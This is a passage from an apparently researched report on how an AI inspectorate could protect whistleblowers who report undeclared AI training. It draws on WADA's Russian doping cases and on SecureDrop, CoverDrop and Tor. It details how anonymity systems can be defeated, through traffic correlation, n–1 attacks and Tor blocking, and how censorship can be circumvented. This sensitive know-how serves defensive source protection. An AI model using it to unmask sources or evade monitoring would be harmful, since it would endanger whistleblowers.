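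Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA in 2010. He later said he had sent about 200 emails and 50 letters. His wife, Yulia Stepanova, an 800-metre runner who had taken banned drugs, secretly recorded coaches and other athletes. WADA believed them but did not then have the power to investigate. It could refer the allegations to sports authorities, but the couple were accusing some of those authorities.

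Another athlete's experience shows how dangerous such a referral could be. In 2012, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova wrote to WADA about Russian doping. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that WADA opened no investigation and that her email was sent to Russian sports officials. In 2013, the Russian athletics federation banned her for ten years after a second doping offence.

WADA's chief investigator eventually put the Stepanovs in touch with a German journalist, Hajo Seppelt. They left Russia with their young son before his documentary was broadcast in December 2014. WADA then appointed a commission under its former president, Dick Pound, and a revised anti-doping code gave the agency investigative powers from January 2015. The commission confirmed widespread doping in November 2015.

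Its report also accused Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of the Moscow laboratory, of destroying more than 1,400 samples shortly before a WADA visit. WADA had told the laboratory to keep them. An inspectorate that gave notice of what it wanted to examine would run the same risk.

Rodchenkov resigned and left for the United States. In May 2016 he told the *New York Times* that he had helped the Russian security service swap athletes' urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA commissioned an investigation by Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, who confirmed the scheme that July. Rodchenkov had taken part in the scheme and was at first a suspect, but he knew things an innocent employee could not have known. An inspectorate should therefore accept reports from people who took part in a violation.

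WADA could investigate the allegations, declare the Russian agency non-compliant and recommend sanctions. It could not grant anyone asylum, restore Stepanova's career or stop Russia from bringing charges against Rodchenkov, who went into hiding under American protection. The International Olympic Committee refused to let Stepanova compete in Rio in 2016 because of her earlier doping ban. That summer, someone broke into the WADA database account that held her whereabouts.

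WADA launched its Speak Up reporting platform in March 2017. Its director-general said whistleblowers had triggered both the Pound and McLaren investigations, according to World Sailing's *WADA launches "Speak Up!"* (2017). The platform gave later sources a clearer way to report than the Stepanovs had, but it did not extend WADA's power inside Russia.

Later that year, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database. Russia handed over its own version in 2019. WADA's investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted test results and planted messages to discredit Rodchenkov. WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russian sport, which an international sports court later cut to two. An AI inspectorate could similarly use a source's copy of a data centre's job records to check the records the state supplied, provided the source could obtain the copy safely.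 The copy would be valuable even if inspectors never published it.

### What an inspectorate could use without the state's help

Much of the design requires neither the inspected state's permission nor the source's trust in her own government. The inspectorate could adopt OLAF's mailbox and its rule that sources need not gather evidence. It could also let people report directly, as OIOS does, and start planning their protection when they first make contact, as the ICC does.

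Sources depend on their own government both for protection at home and for being able to leave the country. Inspectors may also need that government's permission to enter a site and collect evidence that would let them act without relying on the source's account.

Other states can fill some of these gaps. The United States sheltered Rodchenkov when Russia wanted him back, but it might not shelter an engineer who had reported an American laboratory. The inspectorate would therefore need agreements with several host countries, including some that could resist American pressure and some that could resist Chinese pressure. It should make these agreements before it opens the channel, because if it had to negotiate a place for one person, another government would learn that a source existed.

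Host countries cannot protect the inspectorate from a powerful opponent. The Trump administration has imposed sanctions on the ICC's judges, prosecutors and other staff, and *Resilient Justice* (Bochnakian, 2026) argues that these sanctions also deter outsiders from working with the court. An inspectorate could face similar pressure through its bank or the company that hosts its mailbox. It should keep a second copy of the reporting system with a supplier in another country, so that sources can still reach the inspectorate if the first supplier withdraws.

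## Choosing how reports are submitted

An inspectorate could take reports by telephone, through a form on its website, or from a lawyer or non-profit organization acting for the source. It could also use software written for whistleblowers. Two free packages, GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, are widely used, and SecureDrop's developers have designed a more private successor called the SecureDrop Protocol. The channels differ in what they record, whom the source has to trust, and how staff can ask follow-up questions.

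| Channel | What it can record | Whom the source must trust | How a follow-up question reaches her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | Her number, the time and length of the call, perhaps her voice | The telephone company and the person who answers | She calls back or leaves a number |
| Ordinary web form | Her network address, browser and time of visit | The staff who run the server and the company that hosts it | By email, or in a mailbox if the form has one |
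| Lawyer | Her name, notes and letters in a client file | The lawyer, the lawyer's staff and the local courts | Through the lawyer |
| Non-profit intermediary | Whatever she tells it, and traces of how she made contact | Its staff and its computers | Through the intermediary |
| GlobaLeaks | The report, and possibly her network address if she does not use Tor | Whoever runs the server | She logs in again with a receipt code |
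| SecureDrop | Encrypted messages and the time of her latest one | The recipient's staff and its server | She logs in again with a passphrase |
| SecureDrop Protocol | Encrypted messages, with no accounts | The recipient's staff and the program in her browser | Her browser finds the reply after she enters a passphrase |

### Telephone lines, web forms and intermediaries

The person who answers a hotline can ask questions straight away, so a source with a simple story may need only one call. But Myers, an engineer at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains SecureDrop, points out in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) that authorities can ask telephone and email companies for their logs. According to SecureDrop's documentation, investigators secretly obtained such data in many recent American leak prosecutions. A state that controls the telephone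 network could watch for calls to the inspectorate's number. A hotline would therefore suit a former employee who has moved abroad better than someone still working on the project.

A web form is easier to use than the specialized software. However, the source's internet provider can usually see which site she is visiting, and the web server can log her network address. The inspectorate could switch off its own logs, but it would have no control over the logs of a laboratory whose employee filled in the form at work.

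A lawyer can advise a source before she tells anyone else. This matters in the United States, where the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) *Policy* page estimates that about 15,000 people work on frontier AI, some 5,000 of them in research and engineering. It says none of them can be sure when the law would protect a report of serious AI risks. A lawyer can also remove identifying details from a report and keep a dated copy as proof of when she made it, without giving the inspectorate her name. However, a lawyer in the inspected state may have to obey its courts, so she would be safer with one in another country.

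Non-profit intermediaries do similar work for people who have no lawyer or don't know where to report. AIWI offers a contact hub, an anonymous reporting system and advice on operational security, and another non-profit, Psst, also checks its sources' identities. An intermediary could pass on a report in its own words, which would hide the source's writing style. But each intermediary adds staff whom a government could recruit, and an organization that many AI employees contact would be an attractive target.

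GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop are both free, open-source systems built around Tor, and security firms have audited both, according to the Tow Center's *Guide to SecureDrop* (2016), a study of newsrooms. GlobaLeaks is considerably easier to install. At the time of the study, fifteen Dutch news organizations were sharing a version of it called PubLeaks. Many GlobaLeaks sites also accept visitors with an ordinary browser, which helps people who have never used Tor but lets a careless source reveal her network address. SecureDrop's main site for sources cannot be reached with an ordinary browser, so an inspectorate whose sources may not understand the danger should prefer SecureDrop.

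### How SecureDrop works

The programmer Aaron Swartz wrote the original software, and the *New Yorker* launched the first public version in May 2013. Each recipient keeps its own two servers and firewall on its premises. The hardware normally costs $2,000 to $3,000. Anyone who wants the data must serve a legal order on the recipient, which can contest it. If organizations instead shared a server run by another company, that company might receive the order and hand over data without their knowledge.

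To report the undeclared training job, the engineer would open Tor Browser, which sends its traffic through Tor, and enter the inspectorate's onion address, which leads to a server inside the Tor network. The address contains the server's public key, so a state cannot put its own server at the same address. The state could still publish a false address on a forged web page, so the inspectorate should print the real one in many places.

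The site gives her a random codename of seven words, which serves as both username and password. Each word comes from a list of about 7,000, so there are roughly 8 × 10²⁶ possible codenames. A random password of 15 letters and digits has about as many possibilities but is harder to memorize. She doesn't give a name or an email address.

She then types a message and perhaps uploads a file. The server encrypts both with the recipient's public key and stores them. SecureDrop does not record her network address or details of her browser, and it keeps only the date and time of her most recent message. Tor Browser clears the session when she closes it.

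A staff member downloads the encrypted report and opens it in an environment with no internet connection. To ask a question, the staff member leaves a reply on the server, which the engineer can read whenever she logs in with her seven words. SecureDrop sends nothing to her phone, so it already meets the rule that an inspectorate should leave notes for sources to collect.

### Opening files that may contain malware

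A government that wanted to break into the inspectorate's computers could upload an infected document and wait for someone to open it. In the arrangement Myers describes, staff carry each encrypted file to a separate computer, which holds the decryption key and never connects to the internet. The computer runs Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and normally keeps nothing after it shuts down. An infected file might take over this computer, but it could not send its author other reports or even a signal that someone had opened it.

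The newer SecureDrop Workstation does the same job on one laptop. It runs Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine communicates with the server, and others, which have no internet access, open the files. The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

The German security firm X41 D-Sec tested the laptop but not the servers. Its *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026) describes four vulnerabilities, and its *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* rates one as medium and three as low in severity. One flaw meant that files from different sources could end up in the same virtual machine when staff converted them for printing, so a malicious source might have leaked another source's material. The developers fixed this flaw. Two others need a change in how the server and the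 laptop communicate. Because the server does not sign the data it sends, an attacker who had already taken over the virtual machine that relays this traffic could tamper with documents. X41 D-Sec considered none of the flaws easy to exploit and judged the system's security good.

An inspectorate should probably still keep the separate offline computer. The Workstation saves time, but its protection depends on the isolation between virtual machines, and a large intelligence service may know of unpublished flaws in that isolation. Staff should open each source's files in a fresh environment and give colleagues a printout or a retyped summary instead of the original file.

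### Where SecureDrop's protection ends

SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the software, lists possible attackers, including states that can record traffic on a large scale and plant spyware in hardware. But the protection assumes that the source's computer is free of malware, that she has reached the genuine site, and that the organization receiving the report wants to protect her. The first assumption fails if her laptop is monitored, and the last might fail if the inspectorate is infiltrated.

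The server is another weak point, because SecureDrop does not encrypt messages end to end. Tor protects messages on the way to the server, which handles them in readable form before encrypting them for storage. Someone who controls the running server can read codenames and messages as they arrive, and may find readable text from the previous 24 hours in its memory. Someone who steals the server after it has been switched off would find mainly encrypted reports.

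If the police seize a source's computer, they may find that she used Tor, but they should not be able to see which sites she visited unless they interrupt her while she is using it. If they also find her codename, they can confirm that she visited the inspectorate's site, and they can read any replies she has not deleted and write to staff in her place.

SecureDrop also gives every staff account access to the same inbox. This conflicts with the rule that officials tied to the inspected state should not see a report. Because the hardware is cheap, the inspectorate could run separate systems with different staff and let the source choose between them.

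Security firms and researchers have audited the system repeatedly since 2013. For 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024), seven auditors spent 52 working days on the servers and their software. They found one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, and the developers fixed all three. The most serious allowed a malicious administrator to see the codes that other administrators used to set up two-factor login. The auditors also made 15 recommendations, such as encrypting the servers' entire disks and adding defences against floods of traffic. An inspectorate should adopt both, because a hostile state might try to overwhelm the channel.

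Slow handling may be a more common problem than hacking. The Tow Center interviewed 12 journalists and three administrators at ten organizations about SecureDrop. Many newsrooms left the checking to a handful of people, who found it technical and often tedious. Reports had to wait until one of them logged in. At a few organizations, a single reporter ran the whole system, and it went offline if that person left. People at nine of the ten organizations still considered SecureDrop generally valuable, if inconsistent. The study predates the SecureDrop Workstation, which should have made checking quicker, but an inspectorate would still need a daily rota with trained substitutes.

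Operators can also fail to keep the software up to date. In *reSecure Drop protocol*, the programmer Ayende noticed that the news site TechCrunch was running SecureDrop 2.5.2 when 2.8.0 was current.

### The SecureDrop Protocol and cloud hosting

A second copy of the reporting system, hosted by a supplier in another country, would help the inspectorate survive sanctions or a raid. With today's SecureDrop, however, a second copy would also mean that a government could force the supplier to give it access to the running server, where messages are briefly readable. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) proposes end-to-end encryption to remove this danger. The source's browser would encrypt the message before sending it, so the supplier would never hold a readable copy.

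The developers first tried to build this with the encryption used by Signal, a messaging app. Signal changes its keys constantly, so each device must save information about the conversation. On a source's computer, that information could become evidence against her. The developers also considered encrypting this information and storing it on the server. But a SecureDrop site may have only one or two users a day, Myers explains, so a new encrypted file would show that a new source had appeared.

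The developers decided that the source should store nothing, so in their 2023 design her browser recalculates her long-term keys from her passphrase each time she visits. Her first message includes her public key so that staff can encrypt a reply.

Her browser then has to find that reply without an account. If the server let browsers download every message and try to decrypt each one, outsiders could also download the messages, count them, and save them until a quantum computer could break the encryption. The server therefore sends every visitor the same number of encrypted clues, say 500, using decoys to fill the gaps. If a message is waiting for the engineer, her key decrypts one clue, which contains the ID she needs to download the message. Other visitors cannot decrypt that clue, and the server creates new clues for every request.

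### How a recipient finds her messages

The clues rely on Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method for computing a shared secret from public values. It uses a public number *g* and a large prime *p*. Anyone can raise *g* to a secret power and take the remainder after dividing by *p*, but if the numbers are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover the power from the result. *Consider removing Diffie-Hellman operations with inverted keys* (eaon, 2023) proposed extending the method to three parties, and the developers adopted the proposal. All calculations below use remainders modulo *p*.

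1. The recipient chooses a secret key *r* and makes *g*^*r* available to people who will write to her.
2. The sender chooses a new secret *x* for each message. He sends the server the encrypted message, *g*^*x*, and (*g*^*r*)^*x*, which equals *g*^(*rx*).
3. When someone asks for messages, the server chooses a new secret *y*. It calculates (*g*^(*rx*))^*y* = *g*^(*rxy*) and uses the result to encrypt the message's identification number.
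4. The server sends the visitor this encrypted number together with (*g*^*x*)^*y* = *g*^(*xy*).
5. The recipient raises *g*^(*xy*) to her secret *r*. She also gets *g*^(*rxy*), so she can decrypt the number and request the message.

Ayende works through an example with *g* = 5 and arithmetic modulo *p* = 23. The recipient's secret is *r* = 13, the sender's is *x* = 3 and the server's is *y* = 9. The recipient's public key is 5¹³ = 21, and the sender supplies 5³ = 10 and 21³ = 15. The server calculates 15⁹ = 14 as its encryption key and sends the visitor 10⁹ = 20. If the visitor is the recipient, they calculate 20¹³ = 14, the same key. A visitor whose secret is 17 gets 20¹⁷ = 7 and cannot open the clue.

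The server does not need *r* or the visitor's name. It stores *g*^*x* and *g*^(*rx*), but with numbers of realistic size it cannot determine whose public key produced the second value. An earlier version exposed to the server which messages a visitor could open, but in this version the visitor's own computer does the final step.

The server can still see which messages a visitor downloads. If one visitor downloads three messages in quick succession, the server's operator may guess that they belong together. The developers suggested that a recipient's software could sometimes skip a message to make such guesses less reliable.

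Lewis objects in *I'm somewhat perplexed by the new SecureDrop protocol* that the developers use a weak definition of an "untrusted" server and may have left room for active attacks by whoever runs it. For example, a hostile operator could send a visitor one real clue and 499 decoys, then watch whether she downloads the message. If she did, the operator would know that the message's recipient was online at that moment. A state could then compare the time with its records of Tor users. End-to-end encryption would still protect the text of the message.

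### What the proofs cover

Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that checks a model of the protocol against every move an attacker could make under fixed rules, on the assumption that the encryption is unbreakable. They also wrote game-based proofs, which drop that assumption. Each proof defines a task for the attacker, such as telling two senders apart, and shows that success would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The researchers conclude that the protocol gives strong anonymity guarantees. In their benchmarks, it ran at practical speeds in a browser.

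Earlier drafts of the protocol had flaws. The project's list of problems, available through Ecosyste.ms' *freedomofpress/securedrop-protocol issues and pull requests*, includes a way to replace keys when a source submits a report and a case where a server leaves out some journalists' keys. The formal work therefore helped find mistakes as well as prove the final design. But no proof of the protocol can show that the software follows it correctly or that the source's computer is uncompromised.

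A source who stores nothing and derives her long-term keys from a passphrase does not get the same forward secrecy as a Signal user. Signal can discard old keys, so someone who seizes a phone cannot use its current keys to decrypt messages intercepted earlier. The source cannot discard her keys in the same way, so if the police learned her passphrase and had copies of old replies encrypted to those keys, they could decrypt the replies. The inspectorate should delete its replies from the server soon after she has read them, and they should contain nothing that would identify her.

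The protocol also offers message-level deniability, meaning a message contains no cryptographic proof of who wrote it, so a dishonest official could not use the cryptography to convince a court that the engineer had sent it. Deniability would not help her if the text described a meeting that only she had attended, or if the police found the passphrase in her handwriting.

The encryption is hybrid, combining a conventional method with one meant to resist future quantum computers. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *securedrop_protocol_minimal/metadata.rs* uses one such scheme, X-Wing, for metadata. The 2023 method for finding messages is more vulnerable, because a quantum computer could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. Someone who had copied the server's stored values could then test whether a message was meant for a particular public key, even if its text remained secret.

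The protocol was not yet in regular use when the paper appeared in July 2026, but the foundation planned to start integrating it into SecureDrop that year. An inspectorate opening now would have to run the current system on its own premises and wait for the new protocol before relying on a cloud supplier.

### Checking the program in the browser

End-to-end encryption in a browser relies on a program that the server delivers, so someone who controls the server could send the engineer an altered version that copies her message before encrypting it. Today's SecureDrop asks sources to turn off JavaScript, the language that web pages use to run programs, because it gives attackers more to exploit. The new protocol needs to run code in the browser, so it must make that code trustworthy.

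WEBCAT, another project of the foundation, addresses this with a browser extension. Developers sign a list of digital fingerprints for a web application's files. The extension checks each file against the list before it runs and blocks the page if any file has changed. A public record shows which sites use WEBCAT and whose signatures they accept, which makes it harder to remove the check for one targeted visitor. In *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha*, Freedom of the Press Foundation released an early version and invited people to try it.

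WEBCAT can show that the engineer received the program its developers signed, but not that the program is free of bugs or that nobody pressured the developers into signing a bad version, so the inspectorate should ask reviewers in several countries to examine and sign each release. It would also help if Tor Browser included the WEBCAT extension for everyone, because a source who had to install it herself would leave another trace on her computer.

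### Which channels to offer three kinds of source

If nobody is watching an electrician who has worked at a secret data centre, he could use SecureDrop from a private computer. The Intercept, an American news site that takes anonymous tips, advises sources to consider using a separate computer or the Tails operating system. Myers suggests connecting from a café or library. The electrician should find the onion address on the same private computer and avoid his employer's network throughout. He could also report through a lawyer abroad in case he later needs asylum or wants proof of when he reported. He could use the new protocol in the same way once it is ready.

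A researcher should not use a monitored work laptop to contact the inspectorate or look up its address. Tor would not protect her from spyware on the laptop. If she has a computer that her employer has never managed, she can use it away from work to report through SecureDrop. She should write from memory instead of copying files. If she suspects that someone is watching her private devices too, she should speak in person to a lawyer whom she has an ordinary reason to meet. The lawyer could then contact the inspectorate from another country. Routine visits to a building secured by inspectors would be a better option if the agreement provided for them.

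A source in a state that blocks Tor may be unable to reach SecureDrop, and repeated attempts could attract attention. If she travels abroad for work or family, she could wait and report from there, through SecureDrop or a lawyer. At home, she might send a short first message through an ordinary news app with a hidden reporting function, like the one the *CoverDrop White Paper* describes. The inspectorate should not offer her a plain web form instead, because the state could see who visited it. If she cannot travel and has no safe way to reach anyone outside the country, the inspectorate's public guidance should tell her to wait.

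## Hiding contact from a state that watches networks and workplaces

Even if a source uses SecureDrop correctly, her internet provider can often record when she used Tor, for how long, and roughly how much data she sent. If the provider keeps these records for months, an investigator who learns of a report in June can look up who used Tor in March. A state that has cameras in the laboratory and spyware on the staff's phones may not need the provider's records to identify her.

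### What a network observer can work out

An observer can match the two ends of a Tor connection by comparing traffic patterns. If three bursts of data leave the engineer's home and three similar bursts reach the inspectorate a moment later, with the same pauses between them, they probably belong to the same connection. According to *InstantCoFFEA* (2026), a study of such attacks, researchers have moved from standard statistics to neural networks for these comparisons. One system, DeepCorr, was trained on examples to compare two recordings of traffic. A later one, DeepCoFFEA, reduced the computation by turning each recording into a point in an abstract space, where two recordings of the same connection should lie close together. An attacker with 10,000 recordings from each end can then run the network 20,000 times, instead of once for each of 100 million pairs.

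According to *RECTor* (2025), an attacker can watch both ends of a Tor connection by running many Tor relays or by tapping large networks and the exchange points where they meet. The inspected state can already watch the source's end through her internet provider. Traffic to a SecureDrop site stays inside the Tor network until it reaches the server, so the other end is the inspectorate's own internet line. The inspectorate should put the server in a country whose networks the likely inspected states cannot easily tap. The inspectorate's computers could also visit the site day and night to make genuine visits harder to pick out.

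It is hard to say how well these attacks would work in practice. *InstantCoFFEA* points out that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on as many connections as a realistic attacker would see. More connections produce more false matches. If a method wrongly matches one pair of recordings in 10,000, a state that compared one visit to the inspectorate with 50,000 Tor connections would expect five false matches. If the state had already narrowed its search to six people who used Tor that evening, it would expect almost none. Traffic analysis is therefore most dangerous to a source who is already one of a few suspects.

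Website fingerprinting requires watching only the source's end of the connection. The attacker visits the inspectorate's site many times through Tor, records the pattern of data going in each direction, and trains a program to recognize it. Tor sends data in units of equal size, which hides some of the pattern but not the number of units or their order. These attacks do well in laboratory tests but less well when people open several pages at once or the site changes, and they also produce false matches. The inspectorate could make fingerprinting harder by adding random amounts of meaningless data to its pages.

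### The Harvard bomb threat

One case shows that investigators may not need any of these techniques. On 16 December 2013, Harvard's police and others at the university received emailed bomb threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Harvard Student Charged With Making Hoax Bomb Threat*. The sender, Eldo Kim, was a student who wanted to avoid an exam. Kim, who later confessed, had used Tor and an anonymous email account. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2013), in *Tor User Identified by FBI*, concluded from the criminal complaint that the FBI had obtained a list of Harvard users who had connected to Tor and gone through them one by one.

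Kim was easy to find because a threat to Harvard during exams had probably come from a student, and he had used Tor on the university's own network. A source can connect from somewhere else, but she has less control over how many people could have written her report, since only some people would know about an undeclared training job. The FBI also knew from the emails when to look for Tor use. To keep a state from searching the same way, the inspectorate's staff should not reveal to outsiders when a report arrived.

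The list of Tor users at Harvard would have been less useful if thousands of people there had been using Tor that week. An inspectorate could encourage AI workers to use Tor for ordinary browsing, but a laboratory could ban it, so a source is better off hiding that she uses Tor at all.

### Blocking Tor, and getting around the block

Tor publishes the addresses of its relays so that users' software can choose among them. A network's owner can check its logs against this list, and a state can order internet providers to block those addresses. A bridge is a relay that Tor leaves off the public list. Users can request a few bridge addresses from Tor's developers or get one from a friend. Bridges get past simple blocks, and where Tor is legal they can keep a user off the kind of list of Tor users that the FBI seems to have used.

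Censors can request bridge addresses too, and they can learn to recognize Tor traffic. Tor's developers have responded with transports that disguise traffic between the user and the bridge. The obfs4 transport makes it look like random data, WebTunnel makes it look like an ordinary encrypted visit to a website, and Snowflake passes it through volunteers' browsers using the technology behind video calls.

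Another method, domain fronting, makes a connection appear to go to a popular site that uses the same content delivery company as the real destination, so a censor would have to block the popular site to block the connection. This works only if the company allows it. In 2024, 7ASecurity noted that Fastly, a large content delivery company, planned to stop domain fronting on its network.

China has long had one of the most capable blocking systems. When the system flags a server as a possible bridge, it can connect to the server and check whether it responds like one. To counter this, obfs4 bridges respond only to users who know a secret. China's filters later began to block some traffic because it looked completely random, unlike ordinary web traffic.

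Russia began blocking Tor widely in December 2021 and has also blocked bridges. During 2025, its authorities repeatedly shut down mobile internet in many regions and introduced lists of approved sites that would stay reachable during shutdowns. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut most of the country off from the global internet for several days, and bridges cannot help a source without that connection. Even when the connection is available, a transport may work with one provider and fail with another, or stop working within weeks.

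The inspectorate should test several transports from inside each state and advise people to obtain bridges long before they have anything to report. Requesting a bridge address can itself leave a trace. If the state allows a connection and records it, the source may be in more danger than if the connection had failed, because the state could learn to recognize the disguise a year later.

### How CoverDrop hides a message

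A source could avoid Tor if her message looked like traffic that many other people were already sending. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for newspapers based on this idea. Every copy of a newspaper's app sends cover traffic, dummy messages that an observer cannot tell from real ones. *The Guardian* developed the design further with the University of Cambridge and deployed it in April 2025 as Secure Messaging.

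The *CoverDrop White Paper* explains how a message travels:

1. The source opens the messaging section of the app, chooses a journalist and writes her message. The app compresses the text and pads it to 512 bytes, which typically leaves room for more than 800 characters.
2. The app adds her public key and encrypts the message with the journalist's key. It then encrypts the result with the key of the CoverNode, a server on the newspaper's own premises.
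3. Each phone holds a queue of eight messages, which are all dummies if the owner has never contacted a journalist. The source's message replaces the first dummy in her queue.
4. Whenever any reader leaves the app, it waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. New dummies take their place.
5. The CoverNode removes the outer layer of encryption, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It publishes them in a batch of fixed size and fills any gaps with dummies of its own.
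6. Each journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. It succeeds only with those addressed to that journalist.

Replies travel the other way in smaller batches. Every reader's app downloads them automatically, so a download does not show that the reader is expecting an answer.

The CoverNode must collect enough messages before it publishes a batch, or an observer could guess whose message was in it. In the white paper's illustrative settings for an app with up to five million daily readers, the CoverNode publishes 500 messages once it has received more than 500,000, or after an hour if it has received more than 100,000. *The Guardian* said its app had one million daily users (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips*). If each user opened the app twice a day, their phones would send about 170,000 messages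 an hour on average, enough for a batch every hour.

The journalist's software creates a new messaging key every day. Each key is valid for two weeks, after which the software deletes its secret half. A thief who steals the current keys therefore cannot use them to read older messages. Messages also disappear from the source's phone after two weeks.

The app also hides past use. It creates an encrypted file of the same size on every phone, whether or not the owner has contacted a journalist. A source opens hers with a passphrase. On phones with a suitable security chip, the passphrase is three random words, and the chip slows each guess to about a second, so trying every combination would take about 14,000 years. The app's messaging page also looks the same before and after someone sets up an account, according to the University of Cambridge.

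### Where CoverDrop's protection ends

CoverDrop is designed for an attacker who can watch all internet traffic, take over the cloud servers and seize the source's phone. CoverDrop assumes that she will notice the seizure, because someone who secretly copied the phone's storage twice might see that the encrypted contents had changed. It offers only limited protection against spyware such as Pegasus, which can record what appears on the screen.

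The newspaper itself must be honest, because anyone with the CoverNode's secret keys and a record of the traffic could work out which phones had sent real messages. The 2022 design called for the CoverNode to run inside protected hardware, which would make the keys harder to steal, but the 2025 white paper still lists this as a plan.

Six auditors from 7ASecurity, the firm that also examined SecureDrop's servers, spent 44 working days on CoverDrop in early 2024. They found seven vulnerabilities, all of medium severity, and made 26 recommendations. One flaw let an attacker block messages by directing the app to a false server address. Another meant the Android app did not ask for the passphrase again if the source left her messages open. The developers fixed both. But the auditors tested sample apps rather than *The Guardian*'s own. The journalists' software was not ready, so they examined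 a temporary arrangement that used Signal. *The Guardian* would need a further audit to cover its own apps and the journalists' software.

The auditors also warned that an "n–1 attack" might be possible under some conditions. An attacker would hold back everyone's messages except the engineer's, fill the rest of the batch with its own, and see whether a real message came out. CoverDrop makes this difficult by re-encrypting messages as they leave the CoverNode and mixing in new dummies. An attacker would probably also need a recipient who could tell it whether a new report had arrived. A state would meet both requirements if it controlled the network and had recruited someone in the triage unit.

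Luke Hoyland, who leads the developers for *The Guardian*'s investigations team, told Tobitt that messages sent through the app were far better than those from any other channel and had led to front-page stories. He was judging his own product, and the newspaper gave no examples because they might expose sources. He also thinks many people download the app just to contact the newspaper. They would have weaker cover than long-standing readers, because a state could look for engineers who installed the app shortly before a story appeared.

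### Finding a crowd for an inspectorate

An inspectorate publishes no daily news that would attract millions of readers. If people installed its app only to report violations, having the app would be evidence against them. The inspectorate could instead ask a newspaper to add the triage unit to the newspaper's list of recipients. The design in the white paper already allows several people to share an account, and the newspaper could not read a message encrypted with the inspectorate's key.

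The newspaper's CoverNode would still handle every report, so a government could pressure the newspaper. A state could also block the whole app. CoverDrop uses the same delivery network as the rest of the app, which makes it harder to block separately, but this deters only a state that wants its citizens to be able to read the newspaper. The white paper suggests that future versions could send messages through CoverNodes run by different news organizations. An inspectorate could use this design to avoid relying on one publisher, but Tobitt knew of no other newsroom that had adopted CoverDrop by March 2026.

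Alternatively, the agreement could require every declared employee to install an inspectorate app, so that nobody would look suspicious for having it. The app would need a routine purpose, such as a short daily check-in, because otherwise the people who opened it would stand out.

The crowd would also be much smaller. If 5,000 employees opened the app twice a day and sent two messages each time, the inspectorate would receive 20,000 messages a day and need five days to reach the white paper's minimum of 100,000. It could lower the minimum to 5,000 and publish a batch every six hours, but an n–1 attack would then be easier, since the state would have fewer messages to hold back or replace. The inspectorate should stop publishing if the number of messages from a laboratory suddenly falls. It should also ask the agreement's parties to treat an unexplained interruption as a possible violation.

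The state could order a few loyal employees to flood the channel with false reports. The white paper's suggested limit on messages from each network address would not work well if a whole laboratory shared one address. The app would also not reach anyone the state had failed to declare. Construction workers at a secret data centre would still need Tor, a lawyer abroad or a newspaper's app.

### When the state controls the phones and the workplace

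A compulsory app is of little use if the state also controls the phones. The state could issue staff with phones that record the screen and every keystroke, or make staff install an altered version of the app that sends the state a copy of each message. The *CoverDrop White Paper* describes defences such as blocking screenshots and warning users if someone has removed the phone's normal security restrictions. These may help against an ordinary malicious app, but they would do little against an operating system that the state had modified. Guards could also copy each phone's storage every time its owner entered the building and look for changes in the encrypted file.

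Workplace computers are no safer, because an employer can install software that logs the programs people run, the sites they visit and the USB sticks they connect. It can also set up a computer to trust the employer's own security certificate, which may let it read web traffic that would normally stay encrypted. Door records show who was in the room when someone opened a file, and a camera above a desk may film a person's hands while they use a private phone.

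These records can expose the engineer even if none of them shows the report itself. If she leaves her phone at home one evening and goes to a café she has never visited, she breaks a pattern that the state may have recorded for years. The inspectorate could advise her to behave normally, but she may not know which parts of her routine the state is watching. A person under this much surveillance needs a way to contact the inspectorate that is already part of her routine.

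### Routine visits to a secure building

Baker and colleagues propose that the agreement require a state to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectorate secures, perhaps close to their office. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a camera outside would show the same thing whether an engineer had reported a violation or answered routine questions.

Employees should leave all their devices outside, and inspectors should search for hidden recorders, because the state could plant one in someone's clothing without their knowledge. Each employee would then speak alone with an inspector. Inspectors would need enough questions to give employees with nothing to report a reason to stay as long as a source.

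Baker and colleagues also want employees to check what their employer has declared. In one version, the employer puts the declaration on a computer, and the employee reads the parts that concern her work. Representatives of the employer and the inspectorate supervise without seeing the screen. An engineer might discover that the declaration leaves out a training job she worked on, even if she had never suspected a violation. She should tell the inspector later, in private, because the employer's representative might notice her reaction.

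The state would worry that inspectors might use the interviews to steal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree in advance which subjects employees may discuss. Employees could then tell their employer if an inspector asked about anything else. The same rule would let loyal employees describe every interview to the state, so inspectors should ask everyone in the same job the same opening questions and not reveal what other employees have told them.

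Visits are slower than a server and cost much more. The CoverDrop app can collect a message within hours, whereas an employee who visits once every three months may have to wait almost that long to speak. For a project the size of Gemini, with 1,254 listed contributors, quarterly visits would mean about 5,000 interviews a year. Two rooms would be enough if each held ten half-hour interviews a day. But Baker and colleagues note that companies such as the chipmaker TSMC and the cloud provider AWS each have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing everyone at one such company at that rate would take about 160 rooms, so they suggest concentrating on the most relevant staff.

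Inspectors could also choose people at random. Suppose three people at a company knew of a violation and would report it if they had the chance. If the inspectorate invited a fifth of the staff every quarter, it would have a 49% chance of meeting at least one of them in the first quarter and a 93% chance over a year. The inspectorate would have to make the selection itself, because a company that chose could leave out all three.

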